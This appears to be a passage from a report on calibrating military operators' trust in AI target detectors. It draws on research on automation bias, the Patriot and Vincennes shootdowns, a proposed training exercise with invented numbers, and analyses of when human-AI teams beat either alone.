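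High scores are even harder to judge from practice, because only some cases receive them. Suppose 20 of 100 practice detections score 0.95 and all 20 are right. The error rate at that score could still be nearly 15 percent, although the score implies 5 percent. This estimate holds only for conditions like those in practice, so 30 error-free trials in the desert put no limit on the error rate in snow.

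### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggest which errors an exercise should include. In March and April, American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified and shot down a British and an American fighter. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that three aircrew died. A Patriot system also mistakenly tracked a third fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

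Patriot crews see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The icons don't show how uncertain those conclusions are. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor combat identification and an inability to combine Patriot radar data with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reports.

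Training probably contributed to the friendly fire. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of their skills for tracking friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied. A crew that practises almost entirely on missiles learns to treat every missile icon as a missile. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory estimated that 18 percent of engagements in the war hit friendly forces. That is consistent with two friendly fighters out of 11 targets, the other nine being missiles that the batteries appear to have shot down.

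On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The data from the ship's Aegis defence system seem to have been correct, but the crew misinterpreted them. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* (Los Angeles Times), which summarises the official inquiry by Rear Admiral Fogarty, reports that the crew concluded the airliner was descending at the speed of a fighter, when it was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor.

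Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a mix-up over track numbers. The captain asked about track 4474, meaning the airliner, but the computer had matched the airliner to another ship's track, number 4131, and given 4474 to a US Navy jet. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The two accounts differ on why the crew believed the airliner was descending, but neither reports an error in the radar data on the airliner. Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that, after the inquiry, the Pentagon planned to modify the Aegis displays.

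Aboard the nearby USS Sides, whose radar showed the aircraft climbing, an officer named Carlson correctly judged it to be an airliner. Carlson assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture, and did not pass the assessment on.

Teaching crews to doubt the system's output would have helped the Patriot crews, but it might not have helped the Vincennes crew and might even have made things worse. An exercise should therefore include both a confident label that another source contradicts and a correct reading that someone attaches to the wrong contact. It should also include a moment like Carlson's, when a trainee knows something useful and has to decide whether to speak up.

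### What experience of failure changes

Instructors could warn trainees that the AI makes mistakes or let them experience its mistakes during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared these approaches in an experiment with 24 engineering students in Berlin. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them also met two faults during training that the aid failed to report.

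In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22 percent of the warning-only group and 18 percent of the other group overlooked it, presumably because the warning-only group had also learned from the first miss. But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

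An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, described by Bahner and colleagues, tried the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. The groups in these experiments were small, but the results consistently indicate that a failure in training mostly protects people against failures of the same kind. Trainees who use a launcher detector should therefore see it mistakenly box a fuel truck and also see it miss a launcher.

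Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used a later version of the simulation with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all of them a wrong one after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. Two of the 44 students who had already seen a failure followed the later wrong diagnosis (4.5 percent), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4 percent). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

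Five of the 11 students who followed the bad advice had opened every reading needed to recognize that it was wrong. Most of those five apparently looked at the readings without taking them in. An instructor can't tell this from a log of trainees' clicks, and so also has to ask them what the second source showed, as the researchers did.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts, because both tests came within hours of the failure. In a later process-control experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and took a test a week afterwards. The training had produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, which again suggests that experiencing one kind of failure doesn't prepare people for another.

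A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since a few students followed bad advice even after seeing a failure. But the drop from 20.4 to 4.5 percent is evidence that training can reduce the bias, at least over a few hours. All of these participants were civilians or students. The aid in the Berlin experiments also gave its diagnoses without a confidence score, so the students could learn to check more often but had no score to help them judge when checking was most worthwhile.

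### Choosing the cases

Every case needs a correct answer that comes from a source other than the AI and its database. Otherwise the exercise might count an outdated entry, like the one for the Minab school, as correct. A unit can photograph its own vehicles, or use old images of sites that people later inspected on the ground. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, placed artificial targets in real sonar scans from practice missions. That makes the answers certain, but a working detector might respond differently to an artificial object than to a real one.

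The cases should also cover the whole range of scores, since trainees can't learn what 0.60 means from contacts scored 0.95. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how quickly people learn to correct misleading scores. Over 50 trials, with feedback after each, 200 people recruited online judged whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence. The AI was right half the time overall. One group saw an overconfident AI, whose answers were right only half the time when it displayed 75 percent confidence. This group judged 55 percent of the answers correctly in the first ten trials and 87 percent in the last ten. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62 to 19 percent.

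Li and Steyvers also fitted a model that separates two ways of misreading a score:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of displayed confidence

The number b represents general trust in the AI, and w represents how strongly the person responds to changes in its confidence. At a displayed 50 percent, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) are zero, so only b matters. People started out treating 50 percent as about 65 percent. By the end, those with the overconfident AI had a b of −1.9, so they treated 50 percent as about 13 percent. Their general trust changed faster after the AI's wrong answers than after its right ones, which is a good reason to include confident errors in exercises.

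In the group whose AI was more often wrong when it was more confident, 44 percent of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15 percent in each of the other groups. Trainees can probably learn to treat a confidence score of 0.90 as 0.70, but if a system's high scores are less accurate than its low ones, the developer needs to fix the system.

Real confidence scores would be harder to learn than these, which separated the AI's right and wrong answers so well that a perfect learner could have judged 97 percent of the answers correctly. The launcher detector's scores have an AUROC of only about 0.60, so trainees would need far more than 50 cases to learn the pattern from experience. They would do better to start with a table of measured accuracy at each score and use the exercise to practise applying it.

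Carefully chosen examples can also teach people which kinds of cases an AI gets wrong. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, asked people to find traffic lights in blurred road images while a screen showed the AI's answer, bounding box and confidence. People alone were right on 78.5 percent of images, the AI alone on 79.0 percent, and people working with the AI on 77.2 percent. Accuracy was 82.6 percent in another group that used the AI after working through examples of the kinds of images on which earlier participants had relied on it too much or too little.

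Everyone had already read a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image, so working through the examples seems to have added something the card didn't. The choice of examples may also matter, because examples chosen by another method brought no reliable improvement. The lesson had no effect on a second task, answering multiple-choice questions, where the AI was already about 20 points more accurate than people.

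People don't always draw the right lesson from an example. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) built a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine examples and wrote down a lesson after each. Only half identified the topics correctly. Some wrote lessons that were too broad, for instance that the AI was good at questions about people when its strength was musicians.

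People whose lessons were accurate scored 62.8 out of 100 for answer quality, and the rest scored 53.5, although careful people may be better at both drawing lessons and answering. Even those with accurate lessons often didn't follow their own rules about when to use the AI. An instructor should therefore read what trainees have written, and correct a lesson such as "good in the desert" if the detector has passed tests only on desert roads.

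### Answers, feedback and pressure

Trainees should record their own answer before they see the AI's. If they don't, an instructor can't tell whether someone who agrees with the AI relied on it or would have given the same answer anyway. In their 2021 experiment, Mozannar and colleagues suspected that people who could see the AI's answer and already agreed with it sometimes pressed the "use AI" button just to save effort. Recording both answers also lets the instructor score responses to right and wrong AI outputs separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* recommends. However, recording an answer first takes more time, and trainees may defend it simply because they wrote it down.

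Feedback after each case helps people learn, but operators seldom get it in the field. Li and Steyvers expect late or missing feedback to make learning harder, but they did not test this. The first few cases may also have too much influence, since *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) lists anchoring on early feedback as one possible reason people later stop revising their views. A reasonable compromise is to give feedback on each of the first cases and then none until the debrief. The instructor must announce missed targets, because a trainee who overlooked one won't otherwise know. Bahner and colleagues had students log every fault they noticed and gave them feedback on their record after each 20-minute block.

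Partway through an exercise, the AI's confidence scores should stop matching its accuracy while the display looks the same. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) models trust as a product of remembered situations, choices and outcomes, in which recent and frequent experiences count most. It applies the model to an enemy who makes an aid less accurate without changing the reliability information on its display. The enemy could attack in one concentrated burst or in scattered attempts that create doubt slowly. An exercise can copy either pattern, but trainees need a fair chance to notice the drop in accuracy, for example from a weather report.

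Trainees also need other tasks to do during the exercise. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, so a trainee who only has to judge contacts will look more careful than the same person on duty. In the Berlin experiments, students wrote down a reading every minute and responded to an icon that appeared at random. Radio calls and chat messages can serve the same purpose in a headquarters.

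Fatigue can affect judgments of confidence before it affects accuracy. Smith and colleagues analysed results from 36 active-duty personnel who searched sonar scans in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets. With this help, their accuracy held steady through the night, but their confidence ratings became a poorer guide to which of their calls were correct. Their trust in the software also declined, though repeated exposure to its false alarms may explain some of that. A unit that tests people only when they are rested, or counts only correct answers, will miss this effect.

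### Forty contacts in a headquarters

The exercise below combines these choices. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A trainee plays an operator who receives 40 contacts, one every 72 seconds, for 48 minutes. The software has boxed each contact as a possible missile launcher and scored it 0.90, 0.60 or 0.20. For each contact, the trainee:

1. looks at the image without the score and writes down the chance that the vehicle is a launcher
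2. sees the score and revises that figure if necessary
3. passes the contact on, drops it, or checks it against a second source, which in this exercise always gives the right answer

The commander has set a rule in advance. Operators forward a contact without a check if it is at least 80 percent likely to be a launcher, drop it if it is under 25 percent likely, and check everything in between. They have 20 checks for the whole exercise.

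The first 20 contacts come from clear desert, where the scores are accurate. Nine of the ten contacts scored 0.90 are launchers, as are three of the five scored 0.60 and one of the five scored 0.20. The instructor gives feedback on only the first ten contacts, so that contacts 11 to 20 show whether trainees can use the scores without feedback before anything else changes.

At contact 21, the search moves to a snow-covered valley. A weather message arrives among the other chat traffic, and the ground in the images is white. The scores are spread exactly as before, but now only five of the ten contacts at 0.90 and two of the five at 0.60 are launchers. Under the commander's rule, a trainee who knew all this would use 5 checks in the desert and 15 in the snow.

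Trainees can discover the change by checking contacts. A contact scored 0.90 now has only an even chance of being a launcher. If the scores were still accurate, there would be less than a 3 percent chance that two or more of the first three checks at that score would find something other than a launcher, so that result would be a good reason to check every contact from then on. A trainee who checks no contacts scored 0.90 has only the weather message and the look of the images as evidence.

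The designer also plants particular cases:

- Contact 7 is a fuel truck scored 0.90. The headquarters' own movement table lists a friendly fuel convoy at that spot, so the evidence against the label is in another source, as it was for the Patriot crews.
- Contact 9 is a launcher under netting scored 0.20. A trainee who drops it has followed the rule and had bad luck, and the instructor should say so.
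- The images for contacts 8 and 33 each show a second launcher, near the edge, with no box. The instructor announces the first after contact 10 and the second in the debrief.
- During contact 26, a chat message correctly reports that "contact 26" is a launcher, but the sender uses a different numbering and means another vehicle. The grid reference in the message reveals the mistake, which is modelled on the reused track number on the Vincennes.

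The person playing the commander sees only the weather message and the list of contacts that the operators pass on. The best response to the snow is to order a second source for every high-scoring contact until the staff know how well the detector works in those conditions. A neighbouring headquarters, played by other trainees, has a clearer image of contact 30 that contradicts its label. The instructor records whether these trainees share the image without being asked.

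### The debrief

After the exercise, the instructor sets each trainee's reliance beside the detector's actual accuracy. The table shows two invented trainees.

| Conditions | Score | Contacts | Launchers | A passed on unchecked | B passed on unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Desert | 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Desert | 0.20 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | 0.90 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
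| Snow | 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | 0.20 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the commander's rule, a trainee should forward all ten desert contacts at 0.90 without checking them, even though one is wrong, but should check each of the ten snow contacts before forwarding it.

Trainee A used the scores sensibly in the desert but did not adjust to the snow. Four of the nine contacts that A passed on in the snow with a score of 0.90 were not launchers, and A finished with 11 checks unused. Trainee B distrusted the detector where it was accurate. B used 11 checks in the desert, where 5 would have been enough, and ran out partway through the snow. Two of the three contacts that B then passed on with a score of 0.90 were not launchers.

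Smith and colleagues have simple measures for both faults. Misuse is the share of the software's wrong cues that a person accepts, and disuse is the share of its right cues that the person rejects. At 0.90 in the snow, A accepted four of the five wrong cues, so A's misuse was 80 percent. For this exercise, it makes sense to count needless checks as disuse too. B checked five of the nine launchers scored 0.90 in the desert, so B's disuse was 56 percent.

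The written probabilities show how the AI's score changed each trainee's mind. Suppose trainee A first gave contact 7 a 30 percent chance of being a launcher, then raised it to 85 percent after seeing the score. A had noticed that the contact looked like a fuel truck but abandoned that good judgment. The instructor can also compare Brier scores for A's first and revised answers to see whether the AI's scores helped A overall.

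Ten contacts are too few to judge one trainee's habits with much certainty, but a class of 12 makes 120 decisions on contacts scored 0.90 in the snow, which is enough to show whether most trainees missed the change. The instructor should also give the detector's measured accuracy in snow, if anyone has measured it. Otherwise trainees may leave believing that half of its high-scoring detections in snow are wrong, a figure the designer chose for the exercise.

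A trainee may promise in the debrief to be more careful in snow and then carry on as before. *The Belief Update Gate* treats stated beliefs and reliance as able to change independently, so the instructor should follow up with a few new snow contacts, preferably some weeks later. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommend continuously monitoring operators as well as the AI, as air forces already do with aircrew. Repeating the exercise and keeping the tables would be a simple way for a unit to start this monitoring.

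### Distrust and outdated lessons

Planted failures can teach trainees to distrust a useful system. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students' trust fell sharply after the early failure. It recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but never reached the level of students who had not yet seen a failure. The extra caution did little harm in that simulation. Students who had seen the failure looked at 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Trainee B's caution did more harm because checks were limited. An exercise should therefore include long stretches in which the detector is right and checking is wasteful, and the instructor should treat needless checks as errors.

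Telling trainees in advance how many errors to expect would limit their distrust of the AI, but it would also make them more alert than they will be on duty. It is probably better to tell them afterwards that the exercise contained more errors than usual.

Lessons about a particular model can also go out of date. Mozannar and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that people need to update their picture of an AI whenever it changes. Someone who has learned that a detector fails in snow may keep checking every snow contact after retraining has fixed the problem, and may trust the new version in forests, where it has become worse. The habit of looking at the weather and the second source will still be useful.

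A unit can keep the images and the true answers, run the new version on them and replace the scores. The contacts whose scores changed most are good material for a short refresher. If the fuel truck now scores 0.30 but a water tanker has risen to 0.90, trainees should practise on the tanker. The developer must keep these test images out of the new version's training data.

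## How trust calibration affects team performance

Exercises like these aim to match trainees' trust to what the AI can do, on the assumption that well-calibrated trust makes a better team. Konaev, Huang and Chahal make the same assumption in *Trusted Partners* (2021). It is plausible, but "calibrated" can mean that trust matches the AI's reliability on average, or that it rises and falls with the AI's reliability from case to case. A team whose trust is right only on average can perform worse than the AI alone.

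### When to give way to the AI

Suppose an AI and an operator each classify 800 vehicles as launchers or not. The AI is right 85 percent of the time and the operator 75 percent, and their errors are independent.

| | Operator right | Operator wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 510 | 170 | 680 |
| AI wrong | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Total | 600 | 200 | 800 |

The operator and the AI disagree on 260 vehicles, or 32.5 percent. The AI is right on 170 of those, or 65 percent, which is lower than its overall accuracy because the 260 exclude the many easy vehicles that both got right. The team's accuracy depends on how the operator handles these disagreements.

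| What the operator does when they disagree | Right decisions out of 800 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 600 | 75% |
| Tosses a coin | 640 | 80% |
| Follows the AI in a random 65% of cases | 652 | 82% |
| Always follows the AI | 680 | 85% |
| Follows the AI only when its score is high | 700 | 88% |
| Picks the right answer every time | 770 | 96% |

An operator who follows the AI in a random 65 percent of disagreements has matched reliance to reliability exactly, but the team still does worse than the AI alone because the operator follows the AI equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. Following the AI in 85 percent of disagreements, to match its overall reliability, gives 668 right decisions, still fewer than the 680 the AI gets right alone.

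Psychologists call this habit probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the standard example of two buttons, one of which pays out on 70 percent of trials and the other on 30 percent. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70 percent of the time. Someone who presses it on 70 percent of trials and the other on the rest wins 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

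In the row with the high scores, the AI gives a high score to 135 of the 170 disputed vehicles it gets right and to 35 of the 90 it gets wrong. An operator who follows the AI only when its score is high does so 170 times, as often as the operator who chooses at random, but the team makes 48 more right decisions, entirely because of the scores' resolution. A unit that recorded only how often its operators followed the AI could not distinguish the two operators.

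The operator has to choose correctly in more than 65 percent of disagreements to be more accurate than the AI alone. An operator who can't do that would classify more vehicles correctly by always accepting the AI's answer. But accuracy counts every error equally. A commander who considers a wrongful strike nineteen times as bad as a miss may still want a person to be able to stop a strike, even if that lowers accuracy.

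### Errors that people and AI share

If an AI classifies 800 vehicles with 85 percent accuracy, an operator classifies them with 75 percent accuracy, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong about roughly 30 vehicles. Always choosing the correct answer when they disagree would then give 96 percent accuracy. But if the same camouflage netting fools both, they might both be wrong about 90 vehicles. With the same individual accuracies, they would disagree on only 140 vehicles, and perfect choices would give 89 percent accuracy. If the operator were wrong wherever the AI was, choosing between their answers could not improve on the AI's 85 percent.

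*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) extends this into a theory covering any rule for combining two answers and two confidence levels. A rule that ignores confidence and settles disagreements at random gives the average of the two partners' accuracies, like the coin toss in the table. To do better than the stronger partner, the team needs confidence levels that separate right answers from wrong ones, and errors that do not overlap too much. Two radiologists who trained at the same hospital and learned the same shortcuts may be unable to improve on each other.

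The theory's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the team accuracy observed when people and models sorted photographs into 16 categories. Its simple formula for the limit on overlap holds only for two equally accurate partners who do little better than guessing, so a headquarters can't use it to calculate its own limit. The theory also leaves out discussion. An operator who talks to a colleague or finds another image may correct their answers on some of the 30 vehicles that both they and the AI got wrong.

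### How real pairs have performed

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

Human-AI pairs outperformed both the people and the AI working alone when the people were stronger than the AI (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (0.54). Pairs also did worse than their stronger member alone on tasks that required a choice between fixed options, as an operator's response to a yellow box does. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. That average includes both good and bad confidence scores, so it doesn't rule out the gains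 that some experiments found from displaying informative scores.

Vaccaro and colleagues contrast two tasks from one set of experiments, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. In both, people used an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock later asked 160 people online whether two photographs showed the same face (*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 2024). The last two columns of the table apply the 800-vehicle calculation to all three tasks, assuming the errors were independent.

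| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Disagreements they had to get right to beat the better one | Disagreements they got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 69% | 60% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 61% | 86% |
| Faces | 95% | 82% | 91% | 80% | 63% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The figures for birds fit that explanation, though three tasks are too few to prove it. A very good AI is also hard to improve on. In the faces task, the AI is right in about four out of five disagreements, so a person who intervenes has to be right more often than that.

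Participants in the face experiment knew that the software was 95 percent accurate, yet on average they predicted they would be only 81.5 percent accurate with its help. Those who said they trusted it improved by a median of 10 percentage points, and those who didn't by about 6. Carragher and colleagues found that even the trusting group was less accurate than the software alone. More trust helped because the software was much more accurate than the people, but the same trust in an AI that was right half the time would have done harm.

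The pattern also holds for newer models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them missing from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong, but the errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to reverse the result. The analysis excludes simple classifiers, so it is more relevant to a language model that drafts courses of action than to a classifier that detects launchers.

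Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This comparison is exploratory, since those experiments may also have differed in other ways. It suggests that instead of having an operator second-guess every box the software draws, the software could search the images while the operator checks each detection against intercepts and movement tables that the software doesn't have access to.

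Some human-AI pairs perform better than either the person or the AI alone. This happened in the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues when people saw the AI's confidence in each case, and in the traffic-light experiment by Mozannar and colleagues after people had worked through examples. In both experiments, people and the AI were about equally accurate, and people had some way of telling which of the AI's answers to doubt.

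Armed forces that require a person to approve each target may care most whether operators perform better with the AI than without it, and they usually do. But if the AI alone would be more accurate than the operator using it, each unjustified override reduces accuracy, and the force should know by how much. It should still be slow to conclude that the operator is unnecessary, because the AI's advantage holds only in conditions like those of the test. For example, if snow cuts an AI detector's accuracy from 85 percent to 50, the operator becomes more accurate than the AI.

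### Why trust and reliance come apart

An experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada suggests that trust does not drive reliance directly, so a commander who surveys the staff's trust in a system may not be able to predict how they will use it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked online participants to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, when the split was 51 to 49. Participants answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other.

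Every ten trials, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". The ratings did not change significantly in either group, but participants' behaviour followed the aid's accuracy. When they disagreed with the aid, the group with the improving aid became more likely to switch to its answer, and the group with the worsening aid became less likely to.

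The effect was small. The difference between the two groups' trends was significant, but neither trend was significant on its own. The analysis covers only 80 of the 139 people recruited, because Holland and colleagues excluded those whose own answers were little better than guesses. An earlier study with a similar design found that trust declined in both groups, even as final accuracy followed the aid's reliability. Trust ratings in such tasks may be unstable.

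A possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that participants switched when they were unsure of themselves. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and people tend to feel less sure of their wrong answers. But if a person is right 75 percent of the time and an aid is right half the time, the person will be right in three quarters of their disagreements. People could therefore switch more often with the better aid without changing their opinion of it.

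The trust question is also about the system as a whole, while an operator decides about one vehicle at a time. An operator can consider a detector mediocre and still be right to follow it on a clear image of a familiar launcher, but a survey would record that operator's trust as low.

### Ways of measuring trust

| Measure | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Ask people to rate their trust | The ratings may not match what people do |
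| Behaviour | Count how often people follow, check or override the AI | Workload, orders and self-confidence also affect it |
| Physiological signals | Infer trust from heart, skin, brain and eye data | People must wear sensors, and the method still depends on questionnaires |

Questionnaires are inexpensive and can reveal reasons that behaviour doesn't, but people can't accurately report whether their own trust is calibrated. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system they chose, including whether their trust matched its performance. Those who trusted their system more tended to say that their trust was better calibrated, but an over-trusting operator would say the same. Rehman warns that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration, because the survey had no data on how well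 any of the systems performed.

Questionnaires are more useful when they compare trust in the AI with self-confidence. Carragher and colleagues asked people to rate both from 0 to 10 and subtracted one rating from the other. The difference correlated more strongly with how much people gained from the software (0.32) than the trust rating alone did (0.18).

Measuring reliance properly requires recording each person's judgment before and after they see the AI's, as in the 40-contact exercise, and counting the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. A headquarters could collect these numbers in any exercise where the controllers know the true answers. On operations it often can't, because nobody learns the true answer, such as whether a vehicle was a launcher.

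Physiological measures could track trust without interrupting anyone. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people supervised a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. They wore a cap of brain sensors, a chest band, finger electrodes and eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers also logged their clicks. A model using these data accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in trust ratings on trials left out of its training.

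Rindfuss and colleagues tested the model on new trials from the same people it was trained on, and they say the next step is to test it on others. Because the model was trained on participants' own ratings of their trust, it can't be more valid than a questionnaire, though it can replace one that would interrupt a watch officer. It also doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. The most useful measure for judging a team is still whether operators follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

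### The operator's self-confidence

An operator who disagrees with the AI compares its confidence with their own. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people handed more decisions to an AI when they believed it was accurate and fewer when they felt sure of themselves. Belief in the AI had the larger effect. Delegating this way is sensible if people feel surest when they are most likely to be right.

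People's confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. In the face-matching experiment, people's general confidence in their ability had no significant relationship with their accuracy, whether they rated it before or after the task. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, people's confidence in individual judgments only slightly distinguished right from wrong. Those with AI guidance scored 0.13 on a measure where zero means confidence doesn't distinguish them at all. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* is more encouraging. In two experiments on judging the direction of moving dots, people were more often right when they felt more confident, and those with better insight into their own judgments made better use of advice. An operator's stated confidence therefore deserves weight only if someone has checked it against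 accuracy on the same kind of task.

People also become more confident when an AI agrees with them. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, agreement raised confidence by 0.96 points on the rating scale, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. The paper attributes the imbalance to confirmation bias.

Some imbalance is reasonable, as the 800 vehicles show. The operator alone is right 75 percent of the time. When the AI agrees, they are right on 510 of 540 vehicles, or 94 percent, so the operator's confidence should rise by 19 percentage points. When the AI disagrees, an operator who switches to its answer is right 65 percent of the time, so confidence should fall by 10 percentage points. An operator who keeps the original answer is right only 35 percent of the time, so confidence should fall by 40 percentage points unless there is a special reason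 to hold out. In the experiment, participants who stuck to their diagnosis lowered their confidence by only 0.36 points on the scale, and those who switched became slightly surer than before. These reactions look more like a mistake than the rise after agreement does.

An AI's stated confidence can also pull people's confidence in their own answers towards it, even on later questions they answer without the AI. *As Confidence Aligns* had 270 people online judge incomes in three rounds of 40 questions, with an AI only in the middle round. The AI was right 80 percent of the time and displayed 80 percent confidence on average, while people working alone were right 64 percent of the time. People's self-confidence moved towards the AI's in the middle round and stayed closer to it in the last. This happened even when people only watched the AI decide. Telling people after each question whether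 they had been right weakened the effect.

About three quarters of the participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so the drift made their calibration worse. More confident people were slightly more accurate in the first round, but the drift erased that relationship in the later rounds. This matters most if a team automatically adopts its most confident member's answer. Under that rule, people with worse calibration had noticeably less accurate teams (a correlation of −0.43).

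Feedback is the obvious remedy. Recording the operator's confidence before the AI's score appears doesn't fully replace feedback, because the drift carries over from earlier cases.

The results on self-confidence fit those on overall trust. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a system that gave people a cue when it detected over-trust or under-trust. The system improved both their trust and the team's performance. Over-trust meant wrongly believing that the machine would do the task better than the person. Such a cue corrects a particular mistaken choice between person and machine, which is closer to improving resolution than to adjusting an average.

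### Combining the judgments of a staff

A staff has more than two opinions to combine. The simplest method is a majority vote, but it gives a hesitant analyst as much weight as one with good evidence. If the judgments are independent and calibrated, Bayes's rule gives the right weights:

combined odds = prior odds × (odds 1 / prior odds) × (odds 2 / prior odds) × …

Suppose launchers and other vehicles are equally common, so the prior odds are 1. One analyst gives a vehicle a 90 percent chance of being a launcher, and two others give it 40 percent. These estimates correspond to odds of 9, 0.67 and 0.67, which multiply to 4, or a probability of 80 percent. The staff should lean towards "launcher", although two of the three analysts thought it probably wasn't one.

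This method can fail when people are overconfident. In Friedman's survey, statements that national security officials rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. If the confident analyst is like them, the analyst's odds should be about 1.3 instead of 9, which lowers the combined probability to 37 percent and means the vote would have been right. A staff that wants to weight opinions by confidence first needs a record of how each person's confidence has compared with results.

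The prior odds are easy to forget. In the problem with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, an alert from one detector meant a 27 percent chance of a launcher, and alerts from two independent detectors meant an 87 percent chance. Multiplying the odds from each alert would wrongly give 12 percent, because that calculation counts the rarity of launchers twice.

The most dangerous error is to treat opinions as independent when they all come from one AI. If three operators look at the same box, which the AI scored 0.80, and each reports 80 percent because of that score, the formula for combining independent opinions gives 98 percent, even though the evidence still supports only 80 percent.

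*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) shows how such shared errors can affect a team. Participants in virtual-reality headsets watched the ground from a simulated drone in poor light and decided whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed the AI's classification, which was sometimes wrong. Participants worked alone, and the researchers then combined their answers to simulate teams of up to eight.

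Over all trials, a majority vote by eight people was right 89 percent of the time. Weighting the votes by stated confidence raised that to 91 percent, about the same as the best individual in the team. The majority was right 99 percent of the time when the AI's cue was right, but only 43 percent when it was wrong, no better than the average individual. Weighting by confidence raised the 43 percent only to 54 percent, because people who followed the wrong cue were often confident. Even judgments with very high confidence were right only about 58 percent of the time.

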